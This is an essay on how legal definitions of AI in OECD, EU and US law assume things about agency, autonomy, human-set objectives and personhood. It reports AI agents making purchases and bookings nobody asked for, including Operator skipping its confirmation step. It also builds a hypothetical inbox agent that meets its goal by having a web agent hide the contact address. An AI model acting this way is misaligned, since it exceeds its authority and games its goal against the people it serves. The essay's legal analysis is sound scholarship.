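# What Legal Definitions of AI Assume About Agency and Personhood

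## Agency, autonomy and legal personhood, and how a definition can assume them

Laws that regulate artificial intelligence (AI) have to define it, so that a company can tell whether they cover its product, such as a spam filter. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 contains such a definition, and so do US state statutes and Chinese rules. In writing these definitions, drafters also have to take a position, usually without saying so, on whether an AI system acts in its own right or is a tool that people use, and on who is responsible when it causes harm. Lawyers and philosophers discuss these questions under the headings of agency (the power to act, or to act for someone else), autonomy and legal personhood, each of which has more than one meaning.

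In February 2025, a journalist at The Washington Post tested Operator, an AI agent made by OpenAI. (An AI agent is an AI system that carries out multi-step tasks by using tools and accounts, with little supervision.) According to the first-person account in the NZ Herald, the journalist asked it to "find the cheapest set of a dozen eggs I can have delivered", and gave it an address and the logins for some grocery services, which had credit cards on file. Operator found eggs for $5.99 on one site, ran into a $20 minimum order and moved on to another service, Instacart. The journalist walked away from the computer, and a few minutes later an alert arrived from the credit card app. Operator had bought the eggs, though the journalist had never asked it to buy anything, according to The Washington Post's *I let ChatGPT's new 'agent' manage my life* (2025). The AI Incident Database's entry on *Operator*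 puts the charge at $31.43 and adds that Operator had skipped the confirmation step OpenAI had promised before purchases, and that the company acknowledged the failure.

Agents with this kind of access are now common. *Blindsided by AI Agents, Big Banks Scramble to Beef Up Security* (Wright, 2026) reports that Muse, Meta's personal agent, was downloaded more than ten million times in the US in its first forty days. It also reports that several large banks are rewriting their terms of service to keep such agents from acting inside customers' accounts. Meta employees have complained that Muse did things they did not request, according to *Meta Staffers Say Muse AI Agent Made Unauthorized Booking* (PYMNTS, 2026).

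The question of who bought the eggs comes before the question of who should bear the $31.43, which is a matter for liability law. An engineer, a philosopher and a lawyer would answer the first question differently because they mean different things by "agent".

### Three meanings of "agent"

In computer science, an agent is anything that perceives its surroundings and acts on them, so even a thermostat qualifies. Recent writing on AI agents defines them more narrowly. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) requires independent planning and action, without direct, step-by-step human control. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) describes a system that splits a goal into sub-tasks, calls on outside software such as a web browser, carries out intermediate steps without approval for each, and changes something in the world beyond itself. Operator did all of this on its errand, so an engineer can say that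 it acted and mean only that it did these things.

Philosophers usually reserve the word "agent" for something that acts for its own reasons. An agent has goals and a picture of the world, and chooses actions because they serve those goals. This last condition is the hard one to establish. For example, the receipt doesn't show whether Operator bought the eggs because buying them served some goal, or merely produced a series of clicks that ended at a checkout. Visa Kurki's *Legal Personhood* (2023) describes a still more demanding kind of agent, the moral agent, which can deliberate on moral reasons and respond to them.

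Asking the system why it acted does not help much either. Landymore (2026), in *AI Agent Can't Explain Why It Randomly Ordered its Human Meat Proxy*, describes an investor who received 72 eggs that were not on his shopping list. When he demanded a reason, the agent first said it had no good answer, then suggested a misread line on the list. After he pointed out that the list had no line for eggs, it said it had added them without any reason. The investor had checked out the cart himself, so this is a weaker example of an unauthorised purchase than the first case. The missing explanation does not prove that there was no reason. People are also bad at explaining some of what they do, and text that a language model generates about its earlier actions is poor evidence of whether it had a reason for them.

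In law, an agent is a party to a relationship. The American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third)* (2006), a standard summary of US common law, defines agency as the fiduciary relationship that arises when one person, the principal, manifests assent that another person, the agent, shall act on the principal's behalf and under the principal's control, and the agent consents. "Fiduciary" means that the agent owes the principal loyalty. The definition requires two persons who both consent, and Operator could neither be one of those persons nor give consent. The rule on authority is also hard to apply to Operator, because an agent has actual authority when it reasonably believes, from what the principal has conveyed, that the principal wishes the act. A human assistant sent to look up egg prices would struggle to claim a reasonable belief that the principal wanted a purchase. To apply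 the test to Operator, a judge would first have to decide whether it believes anything, which is a philosophical question.

The meanings do overlap. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) points out that computer scientists and lawyers both worry about incomplete instructions and how to get an agent to do what you wanted and no more. Computer scientists have given much less thought to loyalty and to third parties, such as the shop that took the order, and both are central to agency law. The overlap also makes it easy to confuse one meaning with another. *Law at the Speed of AI* correctly observes that an AI agent resembles a legal agent in pursuing someone else's objectives, but then concludes that such a system has legal consequences in the same way as a human agent. That doesn't follow, because a human agent's act binds the principal through authority and consent. Software needs some other rule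 for attribution, the legal step of treating what a machine did as the act of a particular person.

### Two kinds of autonomy

"Autonomy" is similarly ambiguous. It can mean operational autonomy, the ability to work without human involvement, which comes in degrees. *AI Agents Under EU Law* describes a range from agents that need confirmation for every action to agents that run through many steps alone. Philosophers usually use the word to mean self-government, the ability to choose one's own ends.

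Operational autonomy and the ability to choose one's own ends can exist separately. A clerk who needs a signature for every purchase has little operational autonomy at work, yet she decides for herself whether to keep the job. A robot vacuum cleaner alone in a flat works without supervision but does not choose its own ends. In the egg incident, Operator had more operational autonomy than OpenAI intended because the confirmation step failed. It went further than the errand it was given, but nothing in the episode suggests that it had chosen an end of its own.

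Most statutes use autonomy in the operational sense, meaning that a system runs without supervision, but their wording seldom excludes the stronger sense, in which a system chooses its own ends. *Legal Personhood of Potential People* (Kalantry, 2025) recounts that California has barred defendants in civil cases from arguing that the AI acted autonomously. If "autonomously" means only "without supervision", the rule is close to common sense, because leaving a machine unattended does not excuse a person from blame for what it does. If the word also covers a system that chose its own ends, the rule goes much further and makes people answer for aims they did not choose.

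### What it takes to be a legal person

A legal person is anyone or anything that the law treats as able to hold rights and duties. Human beings are natural persons. Companies, states and similar bodies are artificial or juridical persons, so legal personhood does not depend on having a mind. Chesterman (2026), in *From Slaves to Synths?*, sets out the rival theories of the company. One treats the company as shorthand for a web of agreements among people. Another treats it as a creation of the state that exists only because legislators say so. A third holds that companies acquire some reality and interests of their own. A few of its supporters even call companies moral persons, but the theory appeals more to theorists than to judges. Companies became legal persons while that argument was still going on. *The Digital Gorilla* (2026) notes that people can sue a firm without attributing consciousness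 to it.

The company is still an imperfect precedent for AI. Chesterman objects that companies are made up of people, so their decisions trace back to human beings in a way that an AI system's outputs may not. Companies show that a legal person needs no mind of its own and no moral standing, but not that legal personhood would work for an entity with no people in it.

Courts have also held ships themselves liable. In July 1863 the British steamship China, leaving New York, hit and sank the brig Kentucky off Sandy Hook. New York law had required the China's master to take a licensed pilot, and the pilot alone was at fault. The ship's owners argued that they should not pay for the mistakes of a man the state had forced on them. In *The China* (1868), the U.S. Supreme Court held the ship liable anyway. The Court relied on maritime law rather than the law of master and servant, under which employers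 answer for employees. Maritime law attaches a lien, a claim on the thing itself, to the offending ship no matter who holds the ship. English judges had settled on the opposite rule, that a ship was not liable if its owners were not.

Scholars disagree about whether a suit against a ship, such as the China, treats the ship as a legal person. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2025) describes such suits as a kind of personification, adopted because ships do great damage while their owners are far away, and not because anyone believes ships can think. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (Alexander, Simon and Pinard, 2025) describes a suit against a thing as a way to reach persons who are absent or unknown, which gives the thing itself no standing. The China fits neither account neatly. Its owners were in court defending it, so their absence cannot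 explain the result, yet the loss fell only on their property.

Kurki's theory makes this dispute much less contentious. He rejects what he calls the "Orthodox View", that a legal person is anything that holds rights or duties or has the capacity to hold them. Slaves in the antebellum United States could appeal against criminal convictions, which looks like a right, but scholars class them as non-persons. Animal welfare laws plausibly give animals rights too. Kurki also imagines a woman who can own property and sign contracts but whom anyone may hit or kill without consequence. She has the capacity to hold rights, but it would be odd to call her a legal person.

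He instead treats personhood, like ownership, as a bundle of "incidents". Someone can hold some of them without the rest, and no single one is essential.

| Group | Incidents | Typical holders |
|---|---|---|
| Passive: substance | Protection of life, liberty and bodily integrity; capacity to own property; capacity to benefit from special rights, such as those under a contract; immunity from being owned | Infants and adults |
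| Passive: remedies | Standing in court; victim status in criminal law; capacity to suffer harm that the law recognises | Infants and adults |
| Active: competences | Power to exercise the other incidents without a representative, for example by making contracts | Adults of sound mind |
| Active: responsibility | Liability in criminal law, tort law and elsewhere | Adults of sound mind |

On this account, a ship in an American admiralty court bore something like the last incident and hardly any of the others, and arguing over whether that makes it "a person" has little point. This blurs the boundary of legal personhood, and Kurki concedes that the Orthodox View is simpler. But his account makes better sense of unusual statutes. Virginia's traffic code gives delivery robots on the pavement the rights and responsibilities of a pedestrian. Under the Orthodox View, a literal reading of the code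 makes them legal persons. Kurki suggests that the legislature applied an existing set of rules to a new object only to save words (the same code gives rights to bicycles). If a driver crushed one of the robots, the compensation would presumably go to its owner.

Leibo and colleagues also separate the elements of the bundle, and they go further than Kurki. They treat personhood as a status that communities confer when it is useful, so a legislature could make an AI system subject to sanctions without giving it any other element of personhood. Kurki thinks there are limits to what can be made a legal person, and a sip of coffee, for example, cannot. Passive personhood presupposes something with interests, for which things can go well or badly, and active personhood presupposes rational and intentional action. If he is right, a legislature could declare an AI system a person without making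 it one. Creating the "electronic persons" that the European Parliament suggested in 2017 would then depend on whether robots meet these conditions, as well as on legislation.

### Where a statute takes a position

Kurki distinguishes legal personhood from what an area of law presupposes about those it addresses. Criminal law, for instance, presupposes that they are rational agents. AI statutes also have presuppositions, and there are three places to look for them.

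A scope definition determines whether a law applies to something, but not who is liable. Article 3(1) of the EU AI Act covers machine-based systems that work with "varying levels of autonomy" and that infer, "for explicit or implicit objectives", how to generate outputs. It does not specify whose objectives these are, so taken alone it would cover a system with aims of its own as easily as a chess program. The Act does not define "agent", though *AI Agents Under EU Law* argues that an AI agent meets every element of the Article 3(1) definition.

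The list of those who bear duties is less open. The AI Act places duties on, among others, the provider, who puts a system on the market under its own name, and the deployer, who uses it under its own authority. Saying that the deployer "uses" the system already treats it as an instrument. A legislature that assigns every duty in this way does not need to add that AI is not a person, because no duty is left for the system to bear.

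Idaho in 2022 and Utah in 2024 expressly excluded AI from legal personhood, and Kalantry notes that both states took care to keep companies as legal persons. Such an exclusion settles AI's legal status but not who must pay for damage an AI system causes. That requires a liability rule, which a statute can lack even if it has a scope definition, a personhood exclusion or both.

### Three assumptions

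Behind most of these provisions lie three assumptions. They often travel together, but each could fail while the others held.

The traceability assumption is that every objective of an AI system can be traced back to a human. Chesterman writes that negligence and vicarious liability presume a chain of human causation, and the traceability assumption puts a human aim at the start of that chain. The assumption would be false if a system pursued an objective that no user, developer or operator had given it, expressly or by implication. But if anything a system picks up in training counts as implied by whoever trained it, nothing could falsify the assumption, and it would be uninformative.

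The tool assumption is that an AI system is a thing persons use and is never itself an actor in law. Alexander and colleagues find that wherever lawmakers or courts have ruled on the point, they have treated AI systems as objects of law rather than subjects. The law normally attributes the effects of objects to subjects. Chesterman compares an AI system to a pen, whose slip binds the writer. *Operational Agency* (2026) objects that tort law was built for tools with little autonomy and persons with a lot, and that AI is now neither. *Beyond Tools and Persons* (2026) describes a proposed middle category of "legal actors" that bear duties without being full persons. The assumption would be disproved if a court or legislature placed a duty on an AI system itself, with no person as the real bearer.

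The responsible-person assumption is that some identifiable person can always be held responsible for what a system does. Identifying the agent can itself be difficult, as in purchases Fortune (2026) describes, where the retailer may recognise the company that provides an agent but not know which agent placed the order. The assumption would be false if a harmful system had no owner, maker or user whom anyone could find and hold to account. Leibo and colleagues imagine such a system: an AI system that earns enough to pay for its own servers, keeps running for years after its owner's death, and then does damage. Gillian Hadfield and Andrew Koh, whose work *Law at the Speed of AI* cites, describe two ways to prepare for agents that nobody can trace. Lawmakers could require a legally responsible human for every agent, which would make the assumption true as long as people complied. Or they could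 give the agent legal personhood and its own assets from which to pay judgments, which would mean giving up the tool assumption.

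## Objectives: whether the law requires a human to set them

The traceability assumption, that every objective of an AI system can be traced back to a human, was once written into a definition that lawmakers in Brussels and Washington later copied. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of mostly wealthy democracies that issues non-binding standards, adopted the definition in May 2019. Aspen Digital's *Lineage Entries* reprints it, and it covered machine-based systems that work towards "human-defined objectives". The OECD removed the words "human-defined" in November 2023.

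| | OECD, May 2019 | OECD, November 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Objectives | "a given set of human-defined objectives" | "explicit or implicit objectives" |
| What the system does | "can" make predictions, recommendations or decisions | "infers", from its input, how to generate outputs, which now include content |
| What it influences | Real or virtual environments | Physical or virtual environments |
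| Independence | Varying levels of autonomy | Varying levels of autonomy, and of adaptiveness after deployment |

The revision replaced "human-defined", which describes who set an objective, with "explicit or implicit", which describes whether the objective is written down anywhere in the system. A machine can give another machine an explicit objective, and a person can build in an implicit one without noticing. The revision therefore left open who sets the objectives, without declaring that machines set their own.

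Sources differ on why the OECD made the change. The background note in the OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* lists it as one of several clarifications. Digital Watch's *OECD's updated AI definition paves the way for EU's comprehensive AI regulation* goes further and attributes it to AI systems' ability to learn new objectives. If that was the reason, the OECD gave up part of the traceability assumption, but its own commentary suggests that it meant to keep that assumption.

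### Four kinds of objective

That commentary is the OECD's *Explanatory memorandum on the updated OECD definition of an AI system* (2024), and the OECD's *What is AI?* sets out its main passages. The memorandum sorts objectives into four kinds, which can overlap within one system:

- **Explicit and human-defined.** The developer encodes the objective directly, for example as an objective function, a formula that scores how well the system is doing. Game-playing programs and simple classifiers work this way.
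- **Implicit in rules.** A driving system may contain the rule that it must stop at a red light. The aims behind the rule, such as avoiding accidents, appear nowhere in the system, though its designer had them in mind.
- **Implicit in training data.** The system learns to imitate a body of data, as large language models learn to imitate human writing, and takes on whatever objectives the data carry. The OECD concedes that the engineer may be unaware of what these objectives are.
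- **Not fully known in advance.** The system learns what people want by dealing with them. A recommender that gradually narrows down a user's preferences is one example.

Only one of these is labelled "human-defined", although the traffic rule clearly comes from a person too. The recommender is harder to classify because its objective is supposed to be the user's own, but the system has to infer it. If it wrongly infers from one weekend's viewing that a user wants only documentaries, it pursues an objective she does not have.

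The word "objective" is ambiguous when applied to language models. Their developers set an explicit training objective, which is to predict the next word. The objective a finished model works towards when given a task is separate, and may depend on the training data, the user's request and later adjustments by the developer. Nearly every AI system has a human-defined objective if the law means the training objective, but many systems will sometimes lack one if it means the objective behind a particular output. The 2019 wording fits the second reading slightly better because it refers to objectives *for* which a system makes predictions or decisions.

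### Whether tracing an objective to a human shows that a human chose it

According to the memorandum, the setting of an AI system's objectives "can always be traced back to a human" who originates the development process, even when the objectives are implicit. The next sentence adds that some systems develop implicit sub-objectives and sometimes set objectives for other systems. The assumption that a human is the original source of the objectives thus moved from the definition to the commentary, which is not binding.

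The argument behind the claim seems to be that every objective of an AI system has a human among its causes. On this argument, some human started the development process that produced the system, and the system's objectives come from that process, either directly or through what the system learned later.

It is hard to dispute that some human started the process. Even if one AI system designs and trains another, a person started the work that led to the first system. But the memorandum's phrase "a human" makes the starting point sound clearer than it usually is. In a large company, the person who originates a project may be an executive who approved a budget and knows less about the system's objectives than anyone on the team.

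It is less clear that all objectives come from development. The OECD notes that humans and machines both supply input before and after deployment. It adds that a system that keeps learning may come to make inferences its developers never envisioned, so safety assurances made at its release may no longer hold. An objective that a system picks up from a customer's messages or another machine's output comes partly from sources outside development. The developer is still a cause of that objective, but perhaps only in that the system would not exist without her.

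That is a very weak sense of "cause". In the same sense, a mother is a cause of every ambition her daughter forms, including those the mother would have forbidden, and nobody would infer that she chose them. The comparison is unfair to the OECD in that a developer has far more control over a model than a parent has over a child, since she can test it, retrain it or decline to release it. That control is a good reason to hold her responsible for releasing the model, but it does not show that she chose what the model ended up pursuing.

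To choose something, a person needs at least some idea of what it is. The engineer in the memorandum's own remark about training data does not know what the objectives are, so the remark counts against any reading on which tracing an objective to a human shows that the human chose it. A defender of the OECD could reply that the engineer chose the training process, knowing that it would produce some objectives or other. That is true, but a roulette player also chooses to bet, and has to accept the result, without choosing where the ball lands. Accepting a risk can be a fair ground for holding someone liable for the outcome, but it does not mean that they chose it.

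Whether an objective "can be traced" is also a practical question. If a developer wrote the objective into the code, an investigator can look at the code and ask who wrote it. If the objective is implicit in training data, the investigator may first have to find out what it is, then look for its origin in a very large body of text by people who never heard of the system. There may be a causal chain that nobody can follow, which would be of little use to a court.

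The claim is probably true if it is about causes, but then it establishes little. If it is about choices, the OECD's own examples contradict it. The difference matters because the OECD also makes the responsible-person assumption. *What is AI?* explains that the definition deliberately leaves aside liability for harmful effects, but adds that liability "ultimately rests with humans". Inferring this from the fact that a human started the process requires a further premise, that whoever starts such a process should answer for the results. Many people would accept that premise, but it is a policy that legislatures have to adopt, and tracing the process back to a human can't establish it.

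The memorandum also includes humans in its account of autonomy, which it describes as how far a system can learn or act on its own once humans have delegated autonomy to it. This is operational autonomy that begins with a human act, and it fits a company that switches on a system and leaves it to run. It fits less well when a system does something that nobody delegated, as when Operator bought the eggs without the confirmation step. If the purchase counts as delegated because it followed from the user's errand, then "delegation" covers a power that neither the user nor OpenAI meant to give.

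### Who dropped "human-defined" and who kept it

The European Commission's April 2021 proposal for the AI Act followed the OECD's 2019 wording. It covered software that was built with certain listed techniques and could generate outputs for "human-defined objectives". The European Parliament's position of June 2023 used the phrase "explicit or implicit objectives", some months before the OECD Council adopted it. The final Act of 2024 uses the same phrase.

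The Act still refers to a human purpose, but calls it the system's "intended purpose", meaning the use its provider intends for it. Many of the Act's duties depend on this purpose. Recital 12, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, notes that a system's objectives may differ from its intended purpose. The 2019 wording does not make this distinction, because the only objectives it mentions are the ones that humans define.

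A 2024 California law also uses the newer phrase. Its definition of AI covers engineered and machine-based systems, with differing degrees of autonomy, that can work out from their input how to generate outputs "for explicit or implicit objectives". The same definition applies to the state's bar on the defence that an AI acted autonomously. If the definition had kept the older wording, "human-defined" objectives, a defendant might have tried to escape the bar by arguing that a system with its own objective was not AI.

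US federal law has kept the older wording. Section 9401(3) of title 15 of the U.S. Code defines AI as a machine-based system that can make predictions, recommendations or decisions "for a given set of human-defined objectives". Congress enacted this definition on 1 January 2021 as part of the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020, which mainly organises federal research. The definition copies the OECD's first sentence almost word for word, omits the sentence on autonomy, and adds that AI systems perceive environments, turn these perceptions into models and use the models "to formulate options for information or action". Someone who formulates options usually leaves the choice to someone else, so this addition describes an adviser, although the definition also covers systems that make decisions.

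The old wording has lasted partly because later federal documents cite or repeat it. President Biden's executive order on AI of 30 October 2023 reproduced it, nine days before the OECD Council dropped "human-defined". The order's opening section stated the traceability assumption more plainly: "AI reflects the principles of the people who build it", of those who use it and of its data. Yet the same order singled out powerful models that could permit "the evasion of human control or oversight" through deception. These passages are compatible, since a system might evade oversight while pursuing a goal that a person gave it, but the order's definition of AI did not mention a system that evades oversight for a goal of its own.

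President Trump revoked that order in January 2025. The order he signed later that month (Federal Register, 2025) takes its definition of AI from section 9401(3). A Senate bill in the U.S. Congress uses the same definition, and it defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can identify, select or engage targets without further intervention by a human operator. Together, the bill's two definitions describe a weapon that pursues a person's objective but may choose its own targets. They are consistent if hitting a particular target counts as a means to that objective, but not if each target counts as a new objective, because the machine would then have set one.

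### A federal definition that does not mention who sets the goals

Congress had taken a different approach in 2018. Section 238 of the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2019 required the Secretary of Defense to define AI within a year, and subsection (g) supplied a definition for that section in the meantime. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and National Security* (2019) explains that researchers had no commonly accepted definition, partly because they approach the field in different ways. Congress responded by listing five things that count as AI, and a system needs to match only one.

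The list begins with systems that perform tasks in varying and unpredictable circumstances "without significant human oversight", or that learn from experience. Aspen Digital's *John S. McCain National Defense Authorization Act* gives the rest: systems that solve tasks requiring human-like perception, planning or other abilities; systems designed to think or act like a human, including neural networks; techniques, such as machine learning, that approximate a cognitive task; and systems "designed to act rationally", such as software agents and robots that reach their goals through perception, planning, reasoning and action. The references to thinking or acting like a human and to acting rationally resemble the scheme in Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's standard AI textbook.

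None of the five items in section 238(g) specifies where a system's goals come from. Humans appear in the list as the model for imitation, implicitly as designers, and as supervisors whose absence can make a system AI. Section 9401(3), by contrast, includes human-defined objectives in its definition of AI. A single system can satisfy both definitions, because a person can set its goal and then leave it to run unsupervised.

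The item on acting rationally also comes close to describing an agent in the philosophical sense, one that acts for its own reasons. But because of the words "designed to," a plaintiff or an agency would only have to show what the designers were trying to build, not that the machine has reasons for what it does.

### One goal, two agents

An invented example shows how much the wording matters. The manager of a museum ticket office gives an AI agent a single goal, to reduce the number of unanswered customer emails to zero by Friday. This inbox agent answers a few hundred, then works out that the backlog would shrink faster if fewer emails came in. It instructs another agent, which maintains the museum's website, to remove the contact address from every page. The web agent does so, and by Friday there are no unanswered emails.

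The manager set the inbox agent's goal, but she did not set the sub-goal of reducing incoming mail, at least not in any sense she would recognise. Some sub-goals are implied in an instruction. She would have regarded sorting the messages by subject first, for example, as part of the job. Hiding the contact address helps reach the number she asked for but defeats her reason for asking. The web agent's objective, by contrast, came from a machine.

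| Definition | Inbox agent | Web agent |
|---|---|---|
| OECD 2019, Commission proposal of 2021, 15 U.S.C. 9401(3) | Covered, since a person set its goal | Covered if it is enough that it *can* work towards human-defined objectives |
| OECD 2023, final AI Act, California | Covered | Covered, whoever set its objective |
| Section 238(g) | Covered, as a software agent designed to achieve goals by planning | Covered on the same ground |

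Whether the federal definition covers the web agent here depends largely on the word "can". The agent took this instruction from a machine, but it would have carried out the same instruction from the manager. It can therefore make decisions for human-defined objectives even when it is not doing so, just as an empty ambulance can still carry patients. On this reading, the definition covers the system and therefore everything it does, including what it does for objectives that no person set. This is the more natural reading, and it avoids the absurd result that the web agent would be AI when the manager instructs it but not when a machine does.

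A court would probably accept this reading, even though it makes "human-defined" nearly redundant. Nearly any system can accept a goal from a person, so the phrase would exclude almost nothing, and American courts prefer to give every word of a statute some effect. That is a reasonable argument for excluding the web agent, but legislatures often describe the typical case without meaning to exclude others, and nothing in a law about research coordination suggests that Congress wanted to leave out machines with goals set by machines.

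The manager's lawyer, or the museum's insurer, might also deny that there are two systems. The statute does not specify where one "machine-based system" ends and the next begins. If the museum bought both agents as a package, the package as a whole received a human-defined objective, and the order to remove the address was an internal step, like a chess program's plan to win a knight. This argument is harder to make if the agents come from different companies and communicate over the internet.

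The word "can" does not bring every system within the federal definition. A component might accept instructions only from other machines, in a format that no person uses. A court could still bring it within the definition by looking to the objectives its developer set during training. A harder case is a system that has acquired an objective of its own and no longer works towards the ones people give it. If it is still able to work towards them, the federal definition covers it, because the ability is enough. If it has lost that ability, it is covered only if the training objective is the one that counts. The OECD's 2023 wording avoids this difficulty because it does not require a human objective at any stage.

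### The renaming of AI as "Super Intelligence"

On 29 September 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14434, *Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence* (The White House, 2026), which directs federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" or "SI" in their letters, websites, reports and other non-statutory documents. The order's stated reason is that today's leading systems "do much more than imitate or automate discrete aspects of human intelligence". But *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) reports that the order uses section 9401(3) to define Super Intelligence. AI developers typically use "superintelligence" for a hypothetical intellect beyond human abilities. The order's term also covers systems such as spam filters, and its legal meaning still includes objectives that humans define.

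The law firm Wiley Rein, in *Executive Order Rebrands AI as "Super Intelligence"* (2026), explains that existing statutes and regulations stay as they are until Congress or the agencies change them. It also warns that federal terminology may come to differ from that of state laws and international standards. The day after Trump signed the order, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed an order telling state agencies to keep using "artificial intelligence". The dispute over the name does not affect what either government's laws cover, though the older difference over "human-defined" objectives might.

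The order could still lead to a change in the definition. According to Stanciuc's *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* (2026), it gave the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, 60 days to draft a legal definition of Super Intelligence, and the draft must address whether to replace the existing definition. Inside the Suits' page tracking the order, *The government stops saying AI* (2026), put the deadline at 28 November. No draft appears to have become public by 6 December, when Giella described the continuing confusion over the term. Kratsios may still have met the deadline, because the order requires him to send the proposal to the president but does not require anyone to publish it.

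Kratsios could keep the phrase "human-defined", drop it as the OECD did, or define the new term by what systems can do. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a bill from Sanders and Casar with the opposite purpose, takes the last approach. It would ban AI systems that match or exceed human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, as well as systems capable enough to plan and carry out "the disempowerment of humanity". This test does not depend on where a system's objectives came from. But it applies to an "artificial intelligence system", and if that term took its meaning from section 9401(3), the reference to human-defined objectives would apply here too. A developer could then argue that the ban did not cover a system plotting against the government in pursuit of objectives no human had set, even though the ban was meant to cover such systems. The word "can" in section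 9401(3) would probably defeat that argument, as it does for the web agent, but Congress could rule the argument out by deleting "human-defined" from the section.

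## Autonomy in the EU AI Act

The Commission's 2021 proposal, which Digital Policy Alert reproduces, defined an AI system without mentioning autonomy. When EU lawmakers later replaced "human-defined objectives" with the OECD's newer wording, they also adopted its phrase "varying levels of autonomy". Article 3(1) of the final Act makes autonomy part of the definition, so a system with no autonomy is not an AI system under the Act.

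The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) split Article 3(1) into seven elements. An AI system:

1. runs on machines;
2. operates, by design, with varying levels of autonomy;
3. may adapt after deployment;
4. has explicit or implicit objectives;
5. infers from its input how to generate outputs;
6. produces outputs such as predictions, content, recommendations or decisions;
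7. can influence physical or virtual environments through them.

Adaptiveness is optional because the definition uses the word "may". The other elements need not all be present at once. The Commission distinguishes between building a system and using it, and an element can appear in one phase without lasting into the other. A model that stops learning once it is built still counts as an AI system. The Commission's guidelines are not binding, because only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively, but they are the fullest official reading of the definition so far.

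### How low the threshold is

Recital 12 explains autonomy as "some degree of independence of actions from human involvement" and a capability to operate without human intervention. The Commission describes a scale from systems whose every function a person operates by hand to systems that run with no human involvement. On this criterion, only fully manual systems fall outside the Act's definition of an AI system.

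A system that does nothing until someone types in an input has enough autonomy under the Act. The European Commission reasons that such a system generates its output without a human controlling that output manually or specifying it "explicitly and exactly". An expert system that takes a doctor's list of symptoms and returns a recommendation would qualify for the same reason.

Few programs fail this test. A crane that moves only as its operator moves the joystick would fail, but a pocket calculator might pass, because its user types in the numbers but not the answer. Typing 17 × 23 can give only 391, but that does not mean the user specified the answer. A neural network with its randomness switched off also gives one fixed output for each input, and nobody thinks that its user specified the output. The calculator is still outside the Act, because it does not infer anything in the sense the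 Act requires.

The Act's definition separates AI from other software mainly by its capacity to infer. The Commission comes close to admitting this when it writes that autonomy and inference "go hand in hand" and that the capacity to infer is key to bringing autonomy about. It still calls autonomy a necessary condition, which it describes as "some reasonable degree" of independence. The recital's phrase does not include the word "reasonable", and a company with a borderline system might use the word to argue that its system is not independent enough to count as AI, though the Commission's own examples leave little room for that argument.

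### Autonomy as the absence of a person

The recital explains autonomy in terms of how far people are involved and whether they have to intervene. It does not require that the system has preferences, understands what it is doing or could have chosen otherwise. This is almost purely operational autonomy, since it requires only that nobody else is doing the work.

A system's autonomy can therefore rise without any change in its abilities, as it did when Operator's confirmation step failed. A company can also make an AI system more autonomous by removing its human supervisor.

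This is a sensible choice for a safety law. An inspector can check whether anyone approves a system's outputs but would struggle to tell whether the system governs itself, and an unattended machine can do damage whether or not it governs itself. The European Parliament's 2017 resolution on robotics had gone somewhat further, tying a robot's autonomy to an ability to make and carry out decisions free of outside control.

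Specialists on the Act treat the stronger sense of autonomy as a remote possibility. *AI Agents Under EU Law* uses "full autonomy" to mean a level of automation, and warns against confusing it with a theoretical system that modifies its own goals without outside control, which it places in "the domain of science fiction". This dismissal is a little too quick, because Gardhouse and Oueslati (2026), in *The EU AI Act is Not Ready for Agents*, list "gradually shifting objectives" among the failures that agents are prone to. A system whose objectives drift has not chosen them, so it falls short of self-government, but no outside person changed them either. Article 3(1) clearly covers such a system.

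### Objectives and intended purpose

The Act can afford to be relaxed about where objectives come from, because its duties depend mainly on the intended purpose instead.

The European Commission describes an AI system's objectives as internal to the system, and notes that an observer may have to deduce implicit objectives from the system's behaviour. The intended purpose is external and concerns how the system is meant to be used. The Commission gives the example of a company's virtual assistant. Its objectives might be to answer questions about a set of documents accurately and with few failures, while its intended purpose might be to help one department with certain tasks. Achieving that purpose depends on a good model, suitable documents, proper instructions and a place in the department's workflow.

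The European Commission's *Article 3* page defines a system's intended purpose by what the provider specifies in its instructions, sales materials and technical documentation. A system may pick up any number of objectives without acquiring an intended purpose of its own, because that purpose always comes from a human or a company. Since the Act's duties depend on intended purpose, the Act does not need to assume that a system's objectives can also be traced to a human or a company.

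This arrangement makes sense because the Act works largely like product safety law. A provider checks a product before selling it, and can test a system against a stated use but not against an objective that nobody has yet deduced. The danger also depends more on the use than on the objective. Ranking items by their resemblance to earlier favourites is harmless for holiday photos but a serious matter for job applicants. The Act also defines a system's "performance" as its ability to achieve its intended purpose, so a system that pursued some other objective very well would still count as performing badly under the Act.

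### What makes an output a "decision"

Among the outputs in Article 3(1), decisions involve people least. The Commission explains that a system that outputs a decision produces an outcome in its surroundings without any human intervention. This explanation is about automation, although the Commission also describes decisions as "conclusions or choices made by a system", which sounds like deliberation.

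A recommendation becomes a decision when software applies it automatically. Suppose a recruitment program names the candidate to hire. Its output is a recommendation if a manager reads the name and makes up her own mind, but a decision if the program sends out the offer and the rejections itself, even though the calculation is the same. As with autonomy, the difference is whether a person acts before the output takes effect. If a manager approves every name without reading it, the output is still a recommendation, at least formally.

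The guidelines are not quite consistent here, because they also describe predictions as requiring "the least human involvement". Perhaps the Commission means that producing a prediction takes little human help, while a decision takes effect without any.

### Five systems under the definition

| System | Autonomy | Inference | AI system? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat with a fixed rule | Yes | No | No |
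| Minimax chess program | Yes | Disputable | Not according to the Commission |
| Spam filter trained on labelled emails | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Chatbot | Yes, though it waits for a prompt | Yes | Yes |
| AI agent with a bank account | Yes, to a high degree | Yes | Yes |

A thermostat that runs all winter without anyone touching it has more operational autonomy than a chatbot. But if it only switches the heating on below 19 degrees, it executes a rule that a person wrote, and recital 12 excludes such systems. A thermostat that learns when a household comes home is harder to classify. It is probably an AI system if it uses machine learning to find patterns in people's movements, but probably not if it only averages last week's settings, since the Commission excludes a program that forecasts tomorrow's temperature from last week's average.

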